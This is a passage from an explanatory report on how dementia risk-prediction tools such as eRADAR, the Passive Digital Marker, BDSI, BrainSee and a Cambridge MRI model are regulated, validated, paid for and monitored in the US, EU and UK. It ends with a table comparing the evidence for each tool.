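The Cambridge model is a device under the first condition because it measures grey matter on an MRI scan. The scan raised the model's AUC only from 0.83 to 0.84, so a company could drop the scan, lose almost no accuracy and perhaps avoid a review.

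The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the new version drops this statement. The new guidance does not say that risk scores meet the third condition, but it lists several for which the FDA won't enforce device rules. One predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software would need FDA review if it predicted events in the next 24 hours or used genetic variants of no established relevance.

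The full text of the FDA guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes, doesn't mention any dementia risk tool, so how it applies to them is a matter of interpretation. eRADAR, the Passive Digital Marker and BDSI use inputs such as diagnoses and one-off measurements, and none of their predictions is urgent. They therefore look more like the cardiovascular score than the two exceptions.

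The fourth condition is the most likely obstacle. One example in the guidance is software that reads a woman's records after a mammogram and suggests follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but it still counts as a device, because doctors can't see what information it used, whether the test data resemble their own patients or what drove the result. D Cubed's messages did give doctors the main reasons for each flag. In the eRADAR trials, doctors never see the score, and it is unclear how the condition applies to software that produces a list of people to invite.

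A tool that the FDA would have treated as a device in December 2025 may therefore now go on sale without a review, even though there is no new evidence about it. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that inadequately validated risk scores may endanger patients, and they note that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment. The guidance isn't binding, and the agency could withdraw its leniency. For now, a hospital that buys a record-searching tool can't assume that any regulator has examined it.

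### What the FDA accepted for BrainSee

BrainSee analyses MRI scans, so it needed FDA review. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The decision summary that Innolitics reproduces gives the results for the 198 patients in the manufacturer's retrospective study.

| | BrainSee predicted dementia | BrainSee predicted no dementia | Total |
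|---|---|---|---|
| Developed Alzheimer's dementia within five years | 86 | 32 | 118 |
| Did not | 3 | 77 | 80 |
| Total | 89 | 109 | 198 |

BrainSee's sensitivity was 72.9% and its specificity 96.3%, and the company had set a target of more than 70% for each. The FDA noted that the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 64.9%, below the target, but accepted the result because patients whom BrainSee misses will probably have follow-up for their MCI anyway. However, the product's label warns that a falsely low score may delay treatment and give false reassurance. If patients get the same follow-up whatever their score, a low score seems to serve little purpose.

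A high score is more informative. Of the 89 patients with high scores, 97% developed dementia, compared with about 60% of all patients in the study. If the overall rate had been 40%, which is closer to the usual rate for MCI, and BrainSee's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, 93% of patients with high scores would still have developed dementia. Among patients with low scores, 84% would have remained free of dementia, compared with 71% in the study. These calculations can't correct for the 209 patients whom the company left out because their outcomes were unknown.

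The FDA's rules for this type of software require evidence that it is accurate and reproducible and that clinicians can use it correctly, but not that it improves doctors' decisions or patients' outcomes. The agency concluded that BrainSee's probable benefits outweighed its risks, but recorded a "moderate level of uncertainty" about the benefits. One reason for the uncertainty was that 178 of the 198 patients were white and only seven were Black. The company submitted no information about patients' views.

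The FDA authorised BrainSee on the condition that its maker study it in patients who were underrepresented in the first study, including people with less education or other illnesses. The agency also wants to know what happens to patients who get a wrong result. Darmiyan (2025) announced that the FDA had approved a plan for a seven-year study. The company will use data from community clinics, but its partners also include ADNI and other research collections, whose volunteers are often unlike ordinary patients. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, and without one the study can't show whether using BrainSee changes patients' health.

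Darmiyan also promotes BrainSee for use by family doctors at a patient's first contact with the health system. The authorisation covers only people already diagnosed with amnestic MCI, and most patients who mention memory problems to a family doctor for the first time don't have that diagnosis.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

The Medical Device Regulation is still the main EU law for these tools. Software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation, but outcomes related to diagnosis count as clinical benefits under the regulation. As in the US, a company may therefore be able to sell a tool without showing that patients are better off with the diagnosis.

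The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those on training data and human oversight. AI medical devices that need an independent assessment count as high-risk, but these duties don't apply to them yet. The Act has been taking effect in stages since August 2024, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that postponed several stages. A European Parliament summary gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices. An insurer that used a dementia score to price life insurance would face the earlier date, because the Act lists that use separately.

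Even in 2028, some duties may not apply. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports that the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where another law, such as the one on medical devices, already has similar rules for AI.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the UK's medical device rules, which date from 2002 and have since been amended. In September 2025 the agency set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is a poor measure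 of general opinion.

The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The main one, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), is that clinics first use a new model under close supervision, and that the MHRA authorise it more fully once it has been shown to be safe and to work in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular device. None of this is law. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says a government response will follow but gives no date.

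Staged authorisation could suit dementia risk tools, whose accuracy often changes in new settings. But its value would depend on what the MHRA asked developers to show at each stage. If they had to show only that a tool kept running safely and flagging people, it could pass every stage without improving diagnosis.

### Paying for a tool and switching it on

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what is worth buying. Its evidence standards for digital technologies place tools that diagnose disease or guide care in the most demanding tier. NICE asks for studies relevant to UK practice, a plan for tracking performance and an estimate of the effect on budgets. If the tool would require a lot of spending, NICE also asks for a cost-effectiveness analysis. These standards guide buyers and don't replace authorisation by the Medicines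 and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

A cost-effectiveness analysis compares a tool's extra cost with the extra health it produces, usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. The earlier example of 1,000 patients, in which the Passive Digital Marker flagged 234 people, 46 of whom had dementia, shows what such an analysis would need. The prices below are made up.

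- If 30% of the flagged patients accept a memory test at £50 each, 70 tests cost £3,500.
- If 25 of those patients go on to a memory clinic at £600 each, the clinic visits cost £15,000.
- If 10 of them receive a correct diagnosis that they would otherwise have missed, each diagnosis costs £1,850.

A health service willing to pay £25,000 per QALY would need each diagnosis to produce at least 0.074 QALYs, equal to 27 days in full health. That seems achievable, but nobody can confirm it because no trial has shown that finding people in this way improves their quality of life. The software and any care after the diagnosis would also add to the cost.

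Boustani and colleagues wrote that D Cubed's results made a "cost-effective approach" to early detection possible. The trial did not measure costs or patients' health, so it can't support that claim. Stephan and colleagues instead call for research on cost-effectiveness and resource requirements before clinics adopt the tools.

Even after a regulator and a payer have accepted a tool, each hospital or group of practices has good reason to test it. Local staff can run it in silent mode for a few months, then examine some of the flagged patients. If 20 of 100 have dementia, the true share among all flagged patients is probably between 13% and 29%. This estimate is precise enough to show that a tool does far worse than its developers reported, but not to choose between two similar tools. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a research partner of the UK commission, said the real test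 would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to introduce and monitor AI. A small practice is unlikely to have them, so a regional team would probably have to introduce and monitor the tool.

### The five-phase roadmap

Researchers have their own five-phase plan for judging readiness, which a group of Alzheimer's specialists adapted in 2017 from one that cancer researchers had used to validate tests. *The strategic biomarker roadmap for the validation of Alzheimer's diagnostic biomarkers* (Boccardi, Dodich and colleagues, 2021) revised the plan. The revised version covers tests for patients with MCI at memory clinics, and the last column below adapts it to tools that search health records.

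| Phase | What researchers have to show about a biomarker | Equivalent for a record-searching tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A measure looks promising in exploratory studies | Certain entries in records go with dementia |
| 2 | It separates people with and without the disease, and laboratories measure it in the same way | The tool extracts the same facts from different record systems |
| 3 | It works as a test in research cohorts, without influencing the diagnosis | It identifies people with expert-diagnosed dementia in past data |
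| 4 | It works in ordinary clinics, with less carefully selected patients | It works on live records, including those of patients who would refuse a study |
| 5 | Using it improves patients' health | Patients do better in clinics that use it |

The cancer version was for screening and case-finding, so in that respect it is closer to eRADAR's purpose than the Alzheimer's version is.

Boccardi and colleagues stress that the order of the phases matters, because later studies can't repair errors from an early phase. They mention that measurements of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, varied up to fivefold when researchers used different methods. Reviewers of the large literature on one type of brain scan found results so varied that they could make no recommendation. The Toronto kidney model failed because hospital images arrived in a different file format, a phase 2 fault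 that nobody noticed until phase 4.

The 2021 revision made phase 3 easier to pass. It allows retrospective and cross-sectional studies, and in some cases researchers can compare one biomarker with another instead of waiting to see who develops dementia. This saves years, but two biomarkers can give the same result for amyloid without either one predicting how a patient will fare.

The plan's users grade each step on a scale that includes "fully achieved", "partly achieved" and "not achieved". *2020 update on the clinical validity of cerebrospinal fluid amyloid* does this for spinal fluid tests. Boccardi and colleagues acknowledge that the groups grading the evidence had also helped develop the biomarkers, and they introduced a fixed procedure for extracting data to make the grading more transparent. A committee with no stake in the tests would be a better safeguard.

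Phase 4 studies can show how a tool affects clinicians' decisions, as with PredictND, a decision-support program for memory clinics. *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression* tested it prospectively in patients without dementia. After using the program, clinicians changed their forecast for 13% of patients and felt more confident. The program's own predictions for patients with MCI were right about two-thirds of the time. *Potential New Approaches for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias* describes a related study in which 747 patients completed follow-up. Clinicians again changed 13% of their diagnoses and became more confident, but their accuracy did not change significantly. Greater confidence is of little benefit if accuracy does not improve, and a retrospective study of the program alone would have missed this result.

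Phase 5 is the hardest. *Outcomes of clinical utility in amyloid-PET studies* defines clinical utility as an effect on outcomes that matter to patients, such as preventing death or maintaining well-being. It calls this a difficult target in Alzheimer's disease, which lasts for years and has few treatments.

### Does a trial have to come first?

Hardly anyone would defend using a tool without external validation. The main disagreement is over whether a randomised trial must also show that the tool benefits patients before clinics start using it.

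One argument for introducing a case-finding tool without a trial is that the risk is low. Searching records is cheap, and an invitation to a memory test does most people little harm, while many people with dementia have no diagnosis. Doctors also began using cardiovascular risk scores without waiting for trials of the scores themselves. On this view, it would be enough to validate the tool properly, introduce it and monitor it.

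Dementia tools are only partly comparable to cardiovascular risk scores. A high cardiovascular score can lead to a statin or a blood pressure drug, which trials have shown to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so a good score helps doctors give effective treatment to the people who need it most. A flag for undiagnosed dementia leads to an assessment and then to drugs and support programmes with mostly small benefits. Missed diagnoses cause harm, for example when a patient becomes too ill for an anti-amyloid drug, but a tool prevents that harm only if the patient is eligible and the health service provides the drug.

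The D Cubed trial tests the permissive view more directly. Before the trial, the Passive Digital Marker had external validation and required nothing from patients. A health service following the permissive rule could have adopted it in 2022, but the trial found no measurable effect on diagnosis when clinics used the algorithm alone. Ordinary monitoring would probably have missed this. Doctors diagnosed flagged patients more often than other patients even in the usual-care clinics, where nobody saw the flags, so a manager looking at such figures would have concluded that the tool was finding cases.

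A health service that requires proof of patient benefit may wait decades for a clear result and reject a useful tool in the meantime. IU CHOICE was a large trial, but so many patients refused the assessment that it could not show whether a diagnosis helps. A practice can already write to every patient over 80 and offer a memory test, without a trial or a regulator's permission. It would be odd to allow this but forbid a score that selected the same number of people more accurately. However, this argument only supports tools that have been shown in a fair comparison to predict dementia better than age does, and several well-known scores have not.

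The evidence required should depend on what happens after a tool flags a patient. A reminder to ask about memory at an appointment the patient has already booked carries little risk. A permanent "high risk of dementia" entry in the patient's record needs much stronger evidence because it could affect insurance or employment. Offering a drug that can cause brain swelling also needs much stronger evidence.

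A reasonable minimum for tools that lead to an invitation would be a randomised trial showing more correct diagnoses and a workload that clinics can manage. Such a trial takes a year or two and doesn't have to detect a small change in average quality of life. This standard is stricter than validation plus monitoring, and no record-searching tool has met it yet.

Waiting also preserves a comparison group. Once every clinic has a tool, that group is gone and hard to restore, because people whose jobs or income depend on the tool will resist removing it. Kaiser Permanente Washington started building eRADAR into its records before the trial team had published diagnosis rates. If the trial shows no gain, the health system will have to decide whether to undo that work.

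### Monitoring a tool after adoption

Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in NHS hospitals, told the UK commission's press office that performance can change once systems are in routine use. A tool's accuracy can change even if nobody changes the software, which specialists call drift. For example, a practice might switch to a new record system, or doctors might start recording memory complaints under a different code.

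The easiest warning sign to monitor is the share of patients flagged, because nobody has to be examined to measure it. Suppose a group of practices scores 500 patients a month and the tool usually flags 24%, or 120 people. If nothing has changed, the monthly number will almost always fall between about 91 and 149. If it suddenly drops to 60, staff should check for a broken data feed before considering whether their patients have become healthier.

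This check won't detect a tool that flags the right number of people but the wrong ones, so clinicians also have to examine patients. Suppose they examine 100 flagged patients a year and normally find dementia in 20. They could agree to investigate in any year when they find 12 or fewer. If nothing has changed, this would happen by chance about once in 40 years. If the true share has halved to 10%, they would have about an 80% chance of noticing within a year. They also need to examine some unflagged patients to count missed cases.

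A successful tool can trigger the same alarm. If the Passive Digital Marker found enough undiagnosed patients to reduce the share of older people with undiagnosed dementia from 6% to 3%, its positive predictive value would fall from about 20% to 10.5%, with no change in sensitivity or specificity. Pausing the search might still be sensible, even though the tool was not faulty, because about nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have dementia.

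If a tool still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, analysts can recalibrate it. They usually work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If the average predicted risk is 6% and the true rate is 3%, a rough correction is:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(0.03/0.97) − ln(0.06/0.94) = old log-odds − 0.72

A patient's predicted risk of 20% would become about 11%. This works only if 3% is the true rate of dementia, not just the rate of recorded diagnoses.

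Retraining goes further, because it can change which patients the tool flags. A hospital should treat a retrained model as a new version and run it silently beside the old one, so that staff can review the patients for whom the two versions give different results. Regulators need a way to approve such changes in advance, or developers may leave an outdated model in use to avoid another review. HTN reports that the UK commission found current rules don't make this easy and recommended a clear way to plan and authorise updates. The commission also wants manufacturers to report performance more regularly.

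A rule for switching a tool off should be written down before the tool goes live, and one named person should have the authority to apply it. Reasons to suspend the tool include a missing data source, a large drop in confirmed cases, much lower sensitivity in one ethnic group, and a memory clinic waiting list that exceeds an agreed limit. The rule should also cover patients the tool has already flagged. Some of them will have dementia, so the clinic should finish assessing everyone it has invited, even if the flag came from a faulty version.

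### Four tools against the same criteria

The table applies the criteria to four tools. The Passive Digital Marker appears both alone and combined with D Cubed's questionnaire. "None reported" means that no such evidence or authorisation appears to have been published.

| Criterion | eRADAR | Passive Digital Marker alone | Passive Digital Marker with questionnaire | BDSI | Cambridge MRI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
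| Intended use | Choose patients aged 65 or over for a memory test | Alert doctors to possible undiagnosed dementia | The same, using patients' answers too | Identify older primary care patients at raised risk | Predict which patients with MCI will develop Alzheimer's disease |
| External validation | Good, but only two health systems | Yes | Each part separately | Strong: 13 full tests | Partial: follow-up in one Singapore study |
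| Calibration | Little evidence | Poor at the published cut-off | No combined probability to check | Little evidence | None reported |
| Prospective accuracy | About half of high scorers who attended had signs of impairment; low scorers not tested | Flagged patients diagnosed more often; diagnoses not verified | The same | None reported | None reported |
| Effect on diagnosis | Trial results awaited | None detected | Small increase; diagnoses not verified | None reported | None reported |
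| Effect on patients | Trial results awaited | Not measured | Not measured | None reported | None reported |
| Authorisation | None reported; US review may not apply | None reported; US review may not apply | None reported; US review may not apply | None reported; US review may not apply | None reported; US review needed |

The entries are not equally important. Poor calibration matters less for eRADAR than for a tool used to tell patients their risk, because eRADAR only has to rank people correctly for invitations. It matters a great deal for the Cambridge model, since a doctor would use the forecast to advise someone who already knows that their memory is failing. Authorisation is the weakest evidence that a tool helps patients. BrainSee is authorised, but its entries for effects on diagnosis and on patients would be as empty as BDSI's.
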